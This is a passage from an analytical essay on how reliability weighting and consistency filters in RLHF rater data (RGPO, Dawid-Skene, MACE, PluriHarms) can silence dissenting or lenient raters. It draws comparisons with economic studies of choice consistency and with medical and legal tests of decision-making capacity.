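Freedman and colleagues assume that everybody has the same values, so if two people compare the same pair and one picks A more often, the difference must come from $b$. This lets them estimate each person's $b$, up to a common scale. The assumption makes good sense in one of their case studies, where the "teachers" are three kinds of COVID-19 test, because a patient is either infected or not and a laboratory test detects this better than a questionnaire does. It makes less sense for restaurants. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge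 that people's tastes differ and leave that problem to later work.

Suppose the model has learned that polite answers are better, and a new rater, Priya, picks blunt ones 90% of the time. She is as steady as Maria. But if everyone has the same values and $b$ cannot be negative, the best-fitting $b$ for Priya is zero, so her answers have no effect on the scores.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) allows $b$ to be negative. Priya's $b$ would be negative, so each of her votes for a blunt answer would count as evidence for the polite one. This makes sense for a saboteur, or for someone who misread the instructions and is marking the worse answer. For a sincere dissenter it is worse than removal, because her vote counts for the other side. The choices would fit equally well if all the signs were reversed, so that Priya was right and everyone else was contrary. The method resolves this ambiguity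 by starting with equal trust in every rater, which lets a reliable majority determine which direction counts as correct.

Knowing that Priya belongs to a group with different tastes would help, but that can be hard to discover. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that researchers cannot identify hidden types of rater from choices between pairs of responses, and need rankings of three or more.

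Other methods predict $b$ from information about the rater. According to Liu and colleagues' survey of RLHF, *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models rationality as a function of the rater's characteristics, which can include demographic background. If members of some group choose less predictably on average, or want something different from the majority, such a model could give the whole group a low $b$. A member who chooses consistently would then count for less because of other members' choices.

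### Why more observation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system cannot tell irrationality from unusual values by watching people, no matter how long it watches. They divide a person into a *reward function* (what the person wants) and a *planner* (whatever turns those wants into actions). They make the problem as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

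Suppose a man eats cake every evening. He may want cake and be good at getting what he wants. He may want nothing in particular and eat cake regardless. Or he may hate cake and always do the opposite of what he wants. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour, so watching him longer would not help us choose between them.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They prove that, given a reasonable programming language, the three descriptions above are all close to the simplest possible. They also prove, under the same condition, that any account has a mirror image of about the same length, in which his wants and his way of pursuing them are both reversed, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what he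 wants from its opposite. They conjecture, with less formal arguments, that a more believable account is probably longer, such as one in which he enjoys cake but wishes he ate less and gives in when he is tired.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers need *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation cannot supply them. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree, which is why most of us would recognize the man with the cake. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a designer may misjudge how rational someone from another culture is.

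### Estimating reliability from agreement

The noisy-choice model attaches a number to each person's steadiness. Another family of methods, which is older, estimates how often each rater is right when nobody knows the right answers. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the basic version in 1979. It works as follows:

1. Guess the right answer to every item, for instance from the share of votes for each label.
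2. For each rater, estimate how often they give each label when the right answer is A, and how often when it is B. The resulting table is called a *confusion matrix*.
3. Use these tables to guess the right answers again, so that raters with better records have more influence.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

In the third step, the probability that the right answer is $t$ is proportional to

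$$\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j},$$

where $\pi_t$ is how common that answer is overall, and $C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$ is how often rater $j$ gives the label they gave here when $t$ is right.

In July 2026, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, adapted this procedure to language models under the name Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, or RGPO. Raters say which of two responses is better, or call it a tie. The algorithm estimates their confusion matrices and gives each rater a reliability score, which is the average of how often they are right about each kind of answer. These scores become reliability weights. For each comparison, the algorithm adds up the weights on each side, leaving out ties, and calculates an agreement score:

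$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1 - P)\log_2(1 - P),$$

where $P$ is one side's share of the weight. The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the weight is evenly split. The model then learns more from comparisons with higher scores.

### Two dissenters among five raters

Here is another simplified illustration, with two labels and no ties. Five raters label 20 items. All five agree on ten of them. On the other ten, three raters give one label and the same two raters always give the other. Each label is right equally often within both sets, if we go by the majority. When the algorithm starts from the vote shares, the scores develop like this:

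| | Reliability of the three | Reliability of the two | Probability that the three are right about a contested item |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | – | – | 60% |
| **Round 1** | 0.80 | 0.70 | 92% |
| **Round 2** | 0.96 | 0.54 | Over 99.9% |
| **Round 3** | 1.00 | 0.50 | Almost 100% |

The two groups start out nearly equal, but a small advantage for the majority makes its answers look more likely to be right, which makes its members look more reliable, and so on. The data also fit the opposite explanation, in which the two raters in the minority are always right and the three in the majority are right half the time. Under the model, that explanation is about a million times less likely, only because three people outnumber two.

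When the three majority raters have scores of 1.0 and the two dissenters have scores of 0.5, the dissenters' share of the weight on a contested item falls from 40% to 25%. The item's agreement score rises from 0.03 to 0.19, so it looks less controversial even though no rater has changed their answer. RGPO's default setting then converts agreement scores into training weights between 0.50 and 0.88. The contested item's weight rises from 0.51 to 0.59, so the model learns the majority's answer about 15% more strongly than if all five raters had counted equally.

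The dissenters are at a greater disadvantage when the algorithm decides which answer is right. With two possible labels, a score of 0.5 means that a rater's vote is equally likely whichever label is correct, so the vote provides no evidence about the answer. Suppose one of the three majority raters later sides with the two dissenters on a new item. Together they outnumber the other two raters, but the algorithm ignores the dissenters' votes and chooses the other two raters' answer.

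These dissenters were not inconsistent, and could have given the same answers every time they were asked. A rater who tossed a coin for each item would also score about 0.5, and RGPO cannot distinguish that rater from a consistent dissenter because it does not repeat questions. If the two dissenters had dissented on 15 of the 20 items, they would have scored 0.25, and their votes would have counted as evidence for the opposite answer, as Priya's did.

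Huang and colleagues argue that their method will not unfairly penalize raters who received many ambiguous items, because it estimates reliability and the right answers together. That protection works only while the estimated answers to the ambiguous items remain uncertain, and in this example they become almost certain by the second round.

MACE, a widely used relative of the Dawid-Skene method, is harsher. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that MACE assumes a rater is either trying or spamming on each item. A rater who is trying always gives the right answer, and a rater who is spamming picks a label out of personal habit, such as always clicking "no". The model therefore can't represent a sincere mistake or a sincere disagreement. The algorithm estimates each rater's *competence*, which is the probability that they are trying. In the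 example, the two dissenters match the majority half the time, as often as they would by guessing, so their estimated competence is zero. MACE normally uses competence to weight answers, but some researchers have also used it to remove raters who fall below a threshold.

### Why designers want these methods

Careless and dishonest answers are common. Fleisig and colleagues studied two datasets whose creators had separately identified the spammers. Spammers made up 19 of the 123 raters (15%) in DICES-350, which collects judgements about harmful language, and 40 of the 207 (19%) in a survey of online workers. A designer who kept their answers would be training a model partly on the responses of people who had not read the question. But removing the right people is difficult, and Fleisig and colleagues found that common filters often removed dissenters instead.

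Huang and colleagues also object that ordinary training treats a three-to-two vote like a unanimous one, which teaches the model to be confident about questions that divide people. This is a good argument for giving contested items less weight, but it does not require the second step of giving less weight to the people who contest them.

RGPO usually improved performance. The researchers trained two small open models on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. For one model, trained with a common method that learns directly from preferences without a separate reward model, RGPO raised the win rate on a benchmark of difficult user requests from 43.7% to 46.6%. For the other, it lowered the rate from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gain came with a less stable training method on another dataset, HelpSteer2, where the win rate rose from 6.1% to 26.1%. These benchmarks measure how often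 a model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model. They don't measure whether the raters who lost influence liked the new answers less.

Some raters scored low for reasons other than carelessness. In MultiPref, the average reliability was 0.646, and most raters below 0.4 had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 does not record who gave which answer, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of answers as if it were one person. They found systematic differences between the positions, with scores from 0.479 to 0.699, but acknowledge that the substitution may add noise.

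RGPO also removes some comparisons because it cannot train on a tie. It classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting. Huang and colleagues regard the additional ties as ambiguous items that would have interfered with training. Training became about 19% faster, which they attribute to cleaner data, but the model also had 19% fewer pairs to learn from. RGPO tends to give more weight to questions of fact than to subjective ones. For example, all four raters preferred the same explanation of a Sierpinski triangle, a kind of fractal, but they disagreed on a question about how to keep food warm.

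They also tried a simpler filter based on how sure raters said they were, which dropped the 4% of answers that raters had marked as unsure or as random guesses. This raised the first model's win rate on the benchmark of difficult requests from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's improvement, but slightly lowered the raw win rate on another benchmark. Such a filter keeps the vote of a dissenter who is sure of their answer.

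## Do coherence filters remove some groups or viewpoints more than others?

Sometimes, but who they remove depends on how the filter works. In one set of harm ratings, a consistency filter would mainly have removed lenient judges, who were not clearly concentrated in any demographic group. Filters based on agreement have often removed honest dissenters and kept spammers. Outside AI, a Dutch experiment on spending choices found that less consistent people tended to be poorer, older and less educated, but a very similar experiment in China did not.

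### Two measures of inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in two ways. First, they used a program that scores texts for similarity of meaning to find pairs of near-duplicates that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

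Both percentages are less reliable than they look. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 comparisons involved requests that were similar but not equivalent, and the researchers thought one request in each pair was worse, so a gap of 15 points could reflect good judgement. For PRISM, an appendix gives a rate of 55% at the same similarity threshold, based on 43,933 pairs instead of 683. The larger pool probably includes different answers to the same question, which a person has good reason to rate differently.

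The findings about harm rest on the second measure, the *inconsistency ratio*. The researchers calculated it as follows:

1. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three models agreed.
2. For each rater, they took every theme in which that person had scored at least five requests, and calculated the variance of the scores, which measures how spread out they are.
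3. They drew random sets of the same size from all of that person's scores and calculated their average variance.
4. They divided the variance within the theme by the variance of the random sets.

A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores for related requests, such as those about privacy, are as scattered as their scores for unrelated requests. Most raters had ratios below 1. The ratios formed a continuous range with no separate cluster of bad raters, so any cut-off between consistent and inconsistent people is somewhat arbitrary.

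Requests within a theme can differ in ways that matter, so rating them differently is quite unlike changing your answer to a repeated question. For example, one PluriHarms privacy request asked how a particular school records and shares grades, and another asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. The researchers expected raters to find the second more harmful, and on average they did, rating it 51 and the first 28. But a rater who makes that distinction has more variance within the theme than one who gives every privacy request an 80. Some "inconsistent" raters may have been judging each request on its details while others judged the topic.

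### Lenient raters and verdicts on harm

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13.19 points higher on average. Across all raters, those with higher inconsistency ratios tended to give lower average harm ratings, a strong correlation of −0.65. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract describes them as the effect of filtering. If a developer dropped the less consistent half, the overall average would rise by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

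The published figure of 18.6% for reversed verdicts may combine two separate comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and called a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, or about 11%, and panels from the inconsistent half did so on 11. Those counts add up to 28, which is almost exactly 18.6% of the requests. Some verdicts would also change if a developer kept a random half of the raters, and the researchers give no figure for that. The evidence that filtering makes the verdicts stricter is therefore better than the evidence about how many would change.

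Strict raters might look consistent only because they run out of scale. The inconsistency ratio takes care of the simplest version of this problem. If someone squeezes every score into the range from 90 to 100, both variances are small, and dividing one by the other cancels the effect. The problem remains if a rater reaches the top of the scale in some themes but not in others. Here is an invented example in which a strict rater scores everything 40 points higher than a lenient one, up to the maximum of 100:

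| | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores for five requests about weapons** | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| **Scores for five milder requests** | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 |
| **Inconsistency ratio, weapons** | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| **Inconsistency ratio, milder requests** | 0.27 | 0.48 |

The two raters see the same differences between requests, but the strict one appears seven times as consistent about weapons. She appears less consistent on the milder requests, and her average over both themes (0.26) nearly equals the lenient rater's (0.27). So the top of the scale would make strict raters look more consistent overall only if severe themes outnumbered mild ones. That is possible in PluriHarms, where eight of the 14 requests in the similar pairs had average scores above 60.

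Scores from the most lenient raters could help explain the correlation. If it comes from the limits of the scale, people who score nearly everything close to 0 should look consistent too. If they don't, strict raters probably do apply their standards more uniformly. Either way, a developer who filters by this ratio will exclude lenient raters more often than strict ones.

### A missing viewpoint that a demographic check would not find

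Ghafouri and colleagues then tried to predict which raters would be inconsistent. Their model covered 97 PluriHarms raters and included race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion, LGBTQ identity, social media use, experience of toxic content and three psychological factors. None of these was a statistically significant predictor of inconsistency. Of the variation these traits did not explain, differences between topics accounted for about half, and stable differences between raters for only 11%.

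A filter can therefore remove a viewpoint without removing a demographic group. Suppose a developer drops the inconsistent half of the raters and then checks the demographics of the rest. The proportions of women, older people and Black people may have hardly changed, so the pool will look as representative as before. But many of the raters who thought the requests were fairly harmless have gone, and a chatbot trained on the remaining ratings will probably refuse more often. The developer would have to compare the ratings before and after filtering to notice this.

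However, the study is too small to rule out that a coherence filter would remove some demographic groups more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that no trait had a moderate or large effect. In their model, women's inconsistency ratios were 0.044 higher than men's. That difference could easily be chance, but it is about half the standard deviation between raters, which was only about 0.09. If the estimate were exactly right and the pool had equal numbers of men and women, removing the less consistent half of raters would exclude about 60% of the women and 40% of the men. The uncertainty is larger still for Black raters, whose estimated difference was 0.031, but the data are compatible with anything from about −0.05 to 0.11.

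Only the PluriHarms ratings show the link between consistency and strictness, and they all concern harm. Lenient raters might not be less consistent when judging which of two poems is better. The researchers also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by these measures produces a better reward model.

### Filters that reward agreement

Methods such as MACE score raters by comparing their answers with other people's answers to the same questions, so a rater can fail just for giving unusual answers. Fleisig and colleagues tested how often this happens. They applied three filters to DICES-350 and to the survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The first filter was MACE. The second, CrowdTruth, scores raters by their agreement with others but makes allowances for ambiguous questions. The third was each rater's average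 agreement with every other rater, measured by Cohen's kappa. For each filter, they ranked the raters, removed those at the bottom, and checked how many of the removed raters were known spammers.

On the Mechanical Turk survey, no filter at any cut-off was more accurate than keeping everyone, where accuracy is the share of people correctly treated as honest or as spammers. Filtering improves accuracy only if it removes more spammers than honest people, so at every cut-off the filters removed at least as many honest workers as spammers. The workers were giving opinions about their own working conditions, and an unusual answer to such questions may be true.

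The filters did better on DICES-350, where MACE and Cohen's kappa improved accuracy when they removed a small share of raters, with the best results at 2–4%. CrowdTruth soon did worse than no filter as it removed more raters, and it reduced the variety of answers the most. Across both datasets, Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5% of raters. Beyond that, average ratings drifted away from those of the honest raters.

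With a limit of 5%, a developer could remove at most six of the 19 spammers in DICES-350 and ten of the 40 in the survey. Catching the rest by looking at answers alone would mean removing more honest people.

The filters failed partly because designers often assume that spammers click at random. Fleisig and colleagues found that most spammers gave answers much like everyone else's, and that those who did stand out were *less* random than honest raters, tending to repeat the same answer. Suppose 70% of all answers in a dataset are "not harmful". A worker who clicks "not harmful" every time without reading will pass a consistency test perfectly and match 70% of the answers, which may be more than a careful person with minority views would match.

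When the researchers added artificial spammers, all three filters were good at finding those who answered at random. The filters struggled to find spammers who always gave the most common answer, although MACE found them in DICES-350 but not in the survey. Fleisig and colleagues suggest also using other evidence, such as how long people spend on a task or whether they can answer questions with an undisputed answer. This would help dissenters who read carefully, but it could hurt people who are slow or who misread a test question. The researchers note that honest raters sometimes fail attention checks for innocent reasons.

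Their results come from only two datasets, because the creators of most others had thrown away the spammers' answers or no longer had them. The creators of these two datasets may also have mislabeled some honest people as spammers.

### Removals in practice

Dataset builders often combine several checks, which can hide why data was excluded. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting how raters produce data, gives an example in which people judged whether tweets were offensive. Each batch of 40 questions contained five checks. One specified the answer to give, two repeated earlier questions, and two used tweets that the research team had already classified as clearly offensive or clearly inoffensive. The team removed every batch with two or more failed checks, or 12% of the data.

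Under this rule, a rater who sincerely disagreed with the team about its two tweets would lose the whole batch, even if she read every question carefully and never contradicted herself. This was probably rare, because the team chose tweets on which it expected no disagreement. A careful rater could also lose a batch by changing her mind twice. If people changed their answers as often as in the two-week experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, the least consistent rater would have about an 11% chance of failing both repeated questions, and the most consistent about 3%. The real rates should be lower, because people remember a question better when it is repeated within the same batch. Still, two repeated questions are far fewer than the minimum of 15 to 20 that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for estimating one person's consistency.

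Community Alignment, a dataset that Meta researchers built to capture a wide range of preferences, shows how quality checks can work against that aim. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They removed more than 350 raters who had failed several checks. Some of these checks were hard to fail by accident. In one, a user asked for an essay, and only one of the four responses was an essay. The others were about things like a recipe or a Mediterranean cruise.

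Other requirements had less to do with attention. Raters had to explain many of their choices in writing, and the researchers removed people whose explanations auditors repeatedly graded as poor. The explanations had to be in English so that the auditors could check them, even when raters were comparing responses in Hindi or Portuguese. The company that recruited the raters had already screened for some knowledge of English. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences may not represent places where people don't speak English. Requiring written explanations would also exclude a person who knows which response she likes but cannot explain why, as may happen after a stroke that affects language.

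Some people dropped out for practical reasons. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff helped them by video call, and their work was often late or incomplete. In India, 69% of the raters were men. Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of recruitment for underrepresented groups and selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. This balancing can correct the proportions of groups the researchers recorded, but it can't show whether the older people who managed the software had the same preferences as those who gave up.

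The same study suggests another way a viewpoint could look like inconsistency. Raters normally choose between responses written by AI models, which tend to express similar values. When the researchers generated sets of four responses in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one that leaned towards traditional values, such as religion and family ties. Without such a response, a rater who would have preferred it has to choose among four that are unsatisfying in similar ways. In the noisy-choice model, choices between options of nearly equal value are close to random, so this rater could seem unreliable because of the responses on offer. Nobody has tested whether consistency filters remove more people with traditional values for this reason. Either way, it would help to do what Zhang and colleagues propose and ask one model to write four responses representing diverse values,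 which raised the share of sets with a traditional option to 60%.

Removing questions can exclude views as well. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests how well reward models follow different people's preferences about text, images, video and sound. Three doctoral students in computer science labelled every item. The researchers discarded 23% of the items because the criteria for judging them were invalid, and then another 15% because the raters' preferences conflicted. A wider public would probably also disagree about items that divided three people with such similar training, so those conflicting items may have been some of the most useful for studying differences in preference.

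Attention checks are survey questions that test whether people are reading the instructions. In *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?*, Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014) found that passing them was related to politically relevant characteristics, such as age, education and race. Results from those who pass may therefore not hold for the whole public. The researchers recommend using several checks and reporting results for different levels of attention, so readers can see how excluding less attentive people changes the findings. Dataset builders could do the same with raters.

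### Consistency, income and wealth

Economists study consistency in how people spend or divide money. For *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, people divided points between a blue and a red account, at an exchange rate that changed from round to round. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted.

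Suppose a woman doing this task has a budget of 12 tokens. In one round a blue point costs one token and a red point costs two, and she buys 2 blue and 5 red points. In another round the prices are swapped, and she buys 5 blue and 2 red. She spends all 12 tokens each time, although her choice from the other round would have cost only 9. If she prefers more points to fewer, these choices are inconsistent, because no stable ranking of the options can explain both. The blue and red points are equally likely to be the ones that count, so she also pays 12 tokens for a gamble that is no better than one she could have had for 9.

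The researchers scored people by how far their budgets would have to shrink before all such contradictions disappeared. The woman's score is 9/12, or 0.75, and a perfectly consistent person's is 1. In the paper's appendix, Choi and colleagues report that participants averaged 0.881, compared with 0.659 for simulated people who chose at random, and that only 22.8% of participants had no contradictions.

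People with higher incomes and more education were more consistent, as were younger people. In an earlier version of the paper, Choi and colleagues also reported that men were more consistent than women. Among households with similar incomes, education and family circumstances, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15–19% more wealth.

Choi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the experiment measures a general ability to make good decisions. If they are right, there is some case for giving consistent people more say on questions of fact or finance, but it does not follow that their values deserve more weight. A developer who selected raters with this test would shift the pool towards richer, younger and more educated people, whose needs may differ from other people's. For example, advice about debt matters more to people with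 little money.

High consistency does not guarantee good choices either. A participant who put every point into the blue account in all 25 rounds would get a perfect score, even if they could have had many more red points instead. The test checks only whether some stable set of preferences could explain the choices, and caring only about blue points would explain these. A spammer who always clicks "no" can pass a consistency check for the same reason.

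### The same shoppers in a laboratory task and a supermarket

If consistency were a general ability, people who were consistent in an experiment should also be consistent when they shop. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The customers did a simplified version of the Dutch task, with 22 rounds of 11 options each. The researchers also checked two years of records of the customers' meat and vegetable purchases for choices that contradicted one another as prices changed.

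The two scores were unrelated. The researchers got the same result with three other measures of consistency. By a stricter test, 77% of the customers were almost perfectly consistent in the experiment, but only 23% were in the supermarket. Those who passed in the experiment were no more likely than the rest to pass in the supermarket. If a developer used one of the scores to remove the less consistent half of these people, about half of those removed would have been kept under the other score.

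People who were consistent on one task tended to be consistent on similar ones. In a second experiment with 302 customers, Chen and colleagues compared the original task with one about sharing money with a stranger and another about buying ham and tomatoes. The correlations between the consistency scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. In the supermarket records, the correlations between types of food and between years were lower, mostly below 0.2. The researchers suggest that consistency is a collection of different skills. If so, a rater who contradicts himself about privacy may be consistent about medical advice, and giving him one reliability weight for everything would be a mistake.

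The Dutch pattern did not reappear in the Chinese experiment. Income, education, age, sex and scores on a short intelligence test did not predict who was consistent. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The Chinese version was simpler, its participants scored higher on average (0.941), and all of them were regular customers of one chain who had bought both meat and vegetables every month for two years. People with chaotic lives, or whose relatives shop for them, would seldom meet that condition.

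But customers with high incomes and higher intelligence scores did better when Chen and colleagues applied a tougher standard, which also penalizes people for passing up a plainly better gamble. The person who always chooses blue would fail this standard. So even with the same people and the same choices, the definition of good decision-making affects which groups seem to be worse at it.

Consistency increased with experience in both settings. In the experiment, people were more consistent in the second half of the rounds than in the first, and in the supermarket, frequent shoppers were more consistent than infrequent ones. A short test at the start of a rating job may therefore exclude people who would have done well after some practice.

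Some of the supermarket customers' apparent inconsistency came from seasonal changes in taste, not a lack of skill. In spring they shifted from meat towards vegetables, perhaps because the vegetables were fresher. A measure based on fixed tastes over two years counts this shift as a contradiction. Similarly, a user who wants blunt advice at work and gentle advice after a bereavement could look inconsistent to an AI system that has no information about the bereavement.

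### Autism, intellectual disability and dementia

Autistic adults chose more consistently than a comparison group in *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions* (Farmer, Baron-Cohen and Skylark, 2017), contrary to the usual picture of who is good at making decisions. Participants chose between two consumer products while a third, less attractive product was also on offer. Changing the third product often made people switch their preference between the other two, although it gave them no new information about either. Autistic participants switched less and took longer to decide, but the extra time did not explain the difference in switching.

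By this measure, a consistency filter would favour autistic people. Yudkowsky had mentioned them, along with infants, when he worried about minds that might not fit his scheme. An agreement filter could work against an autistic person with settled but unusual tastes.

Later evidence about autism and rational choice is mixed. In *Rethinking Fast and Slow Processing in Autism*, Taylor, Farmer and colleagues (2022) found that autistic and non-autistic people generally did not differ in how much they used fast or slow thinking. This counts against a popular explanation for results like Farmer's, which is that autistic people rely more on slow, deliberate thinking. Autistic raters may not be more consistent in every kind of task, and nobody has compared them with other raters on the harm judgements or chatbot comparisons that developers use.

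Even less is known about people with intellectual disabilities or dementia. PluriHarms' model of inconsistency did not include disability, and Community Alignment's balanced subset accounts only for age, gender and ethnicity. Results for other groups in these studies are a poor substitute, because most older people do not have dementia and a person who left school early may have no difficulty understanding a question. The Chinese customers' intelligence scores don't help either, because these customers all managed their own regular shopping and could follow the rules of an abstract task about tokens.

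Many people with these conditions would never reach a consistency filter. They would first have to find the work online, learn the software, read four long responses and perhaps write their reasons in English. Someone who gives up at any of these stages leaves no ratings, so researchers cannot tell how inconsistent she would have been or what she would have preferred.

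## How have doctors and courts decided who is competent to choose?

Doctors and courts have used three kinds of test. Under a *status* test, a diagnosis or similar label determines whether a person is competent. Under an *outcome* test, an unwise choice counts as proof that the person is unfit to choose. Under a *functional* test, an assessor checks whether the person can understand the facts, apply them to their own situation, reason about them and state a choice. Most jurisdictions now require a functional test (Kim, Kane and colleagues, 2021, *Broad concepts and messy realities*).

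The English case *Re C* shows how much the choice of test matters. C was a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. He had gangrene in his foot, and a surgeon thought he would probably die without an amputation below the knee, but C refused. He also believed, wrongly, that he had once been a great doctor. A status test would have excluded him because of his schizophrenia, and an outcome test because he preferred a high risk of death to losing his leg. The judge instead asked whether C could take in the information, believe it and weigh it. He decided that C could and forbade the hospital to amputate without C's consent, and C survived with his leg.

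### Diagnoses and unwise choices

In the early twentieth century, a diagnosis was often enough for someone to be judged incompetent, according to *Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity in Older Adults* (2007). In a study of 338 patients newly admitted to psychiatric wards in London, described in the medical research digest NEJM Clinician, researchers judged that 97% of those with mania and 81% of those with schizophrenia lacked capacity. Among these patients, a rule that excluded everyone with mania would have been wrong about 3% of them, but the same rule for schizophrenia would have been wrong about one in five. A diagnosis also usually outlasts the crisis that brought someone into hospital, so such a rule could continue to exclude people after they regained capacity.

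A status test also turns any bias in diagnosis into a bias in who may choose. *Disparities in Mental Health Care* (Smith, Henderson and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research at an American psychiatric hospital where African American patients were more likely than white patients to be diagnosed with schizophrenia. Population data suggest that the illness is equally common in both groups.

An outcome test is flawed because patients can pass it only by choosing what the assessor would have chosen. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, forbids treating a person as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise, or merely because of the person's age, appearance or condition. The word "merely" still allows an odd choice to raise a doubt, which an assessor then has to investigate.

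Status still matters under the Act, because a finding of incapacity requires an impairment of the mind or brain. Nobody can declare a healthy man incapable for gambling away his savings, but a man with dementia who does the same may face an assessment. The UN Committee mentioned earlier objects to using any of the three kinds of test to take away legal capacity.

### What a functional test measures

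In 1977 the psychiatrist Loren Roth and his colleagues Alan Meisel and Charles Lidz listed five tests that doctors, courts and scholars were using:

1. *Evidencing a choice.* The patient states a preference, whatever it is.
2. *Reasonable outcome.* The patient chooses what a reasonable person would choose.
3. *Rational reasons.* The patient's reasons make sense and are not a product of mental illness.
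4. *Ability to understand.* The patient is able to understand the risks, benefits and alternatives.
5. *Actual understanding.* The patient has in fact understood them, which the doctor checks by asking.

A woman might refuse a heart operation because her late mother distrusted surgeons, even though she can describe the operation and its risks accurately. She would pass the first, fourth and fifth tests and probably fail the second. Whether she passed the third would depend on what the assessor thinks of deferring to one's mother.

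Appelbaum and Grisso's *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988) replaced this list with four abilities: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating one's situation and its consequences, and reasoning about the information. It left out the outcome test. The Mental Capacity Act similarly requires a person to be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. A person who lacks any one of these abilities can be found to lack capacity, but only for the decision in question.

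*Appreciation* causes the most argument. A patient may be able to explain what schizophrenia is and what a drug does for it, yet deny that he has it. *Complexities of competency and informed consent* (Labovich, 2025) describes how American courts have reached opposite conclusions about such patients. In 1994 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin found a man competent to refuse antipsychotic medication although he did not accept that he was ill, because state law required him to understand only the treatment. In 2017 a California court found a patient with a similar lack of insight incompetent.

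Labovich sides with the California court. If an illness prevents someone from seeing that he is ill, she argues, the illness determines his choice. But she acknowledges that a patient may deny a diagnosis to avoid stigma, and that courts could use denial against people with unpopular ideas. Her proposed law would count denial only if it had lasted six months, persisted despite contrary evidence, and came with absurd explanations. A patient whose doctor had misdiagnosed him would at least have a chance to give a sensible explanation.

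### Different tests exclude different people

The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study was the largest early comparison of these abilities. For *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, Grisso and Appelbaum (1995) tested 75 people in hospital with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. They also tested 249 people without these illnesses, matched by age, sex, race, education and occupation. Participants explained medical information in their own words and worked through a treatment decision. The patients also answered questions about whether they accepted their diagnosis and whether treatment might help them.

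The researchers set the cut-offs for understanding and reasoning so low that fewer than 5% of the healthy participants would fall below them. These are the percentages who did badly enough to count as impaired:

| | Schizophrenia | Depression | Heart disease | Healthy comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Understanding** | 28% | 5% | 7% | 2% |
| **Reasoning** | 24% | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| **Appreciation** | 23% | 12% | 2% | Not tested |
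| **At least one of these** | 52% | 24% | 12% | 4% |

About three-quarters of the patients with schizophrenia would pass any given test, but fewer than half would pass all three. Among the patients with depression, the percentages correspond to 5 failures on understanding, 7 on reasoning and 11 on appreciation. Those 23 failures came from 22 people, so only one patient failed more than one test. A hospital that switched from testing understanding to testing appreciation would therefore exclude almost entirely different depressed patients. *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, an analysis of the same groups, found no sign that the tests could be ranked from lenient to strict.

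On the weakest test, only 3% of the patients with schizophrenia were unable to choose between treatments for an imaginary patient, compared with 12% of the healthy people matched to them. That difference could be chance, but the results show that a severely ill person may easily name a preference while a healthy person may have trouble deciding.

Two parts of the reasoning test came close to measuring coherence. One tested whether people could follow transitive reasoning, such as inferring that A is better than C because A is better than B and B is better than C. About 32% of the patients with schizophrenia scored in the lowest category, compared with 15% of the healthy people. The other measured how consistently people applied their own preferences when choosing between options. On that part, 49% of the patients and 36% of the healthy people scored in the lowest category. If such a score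 were enough to lose the right to choose, more than a third of the healthy people would lose it.

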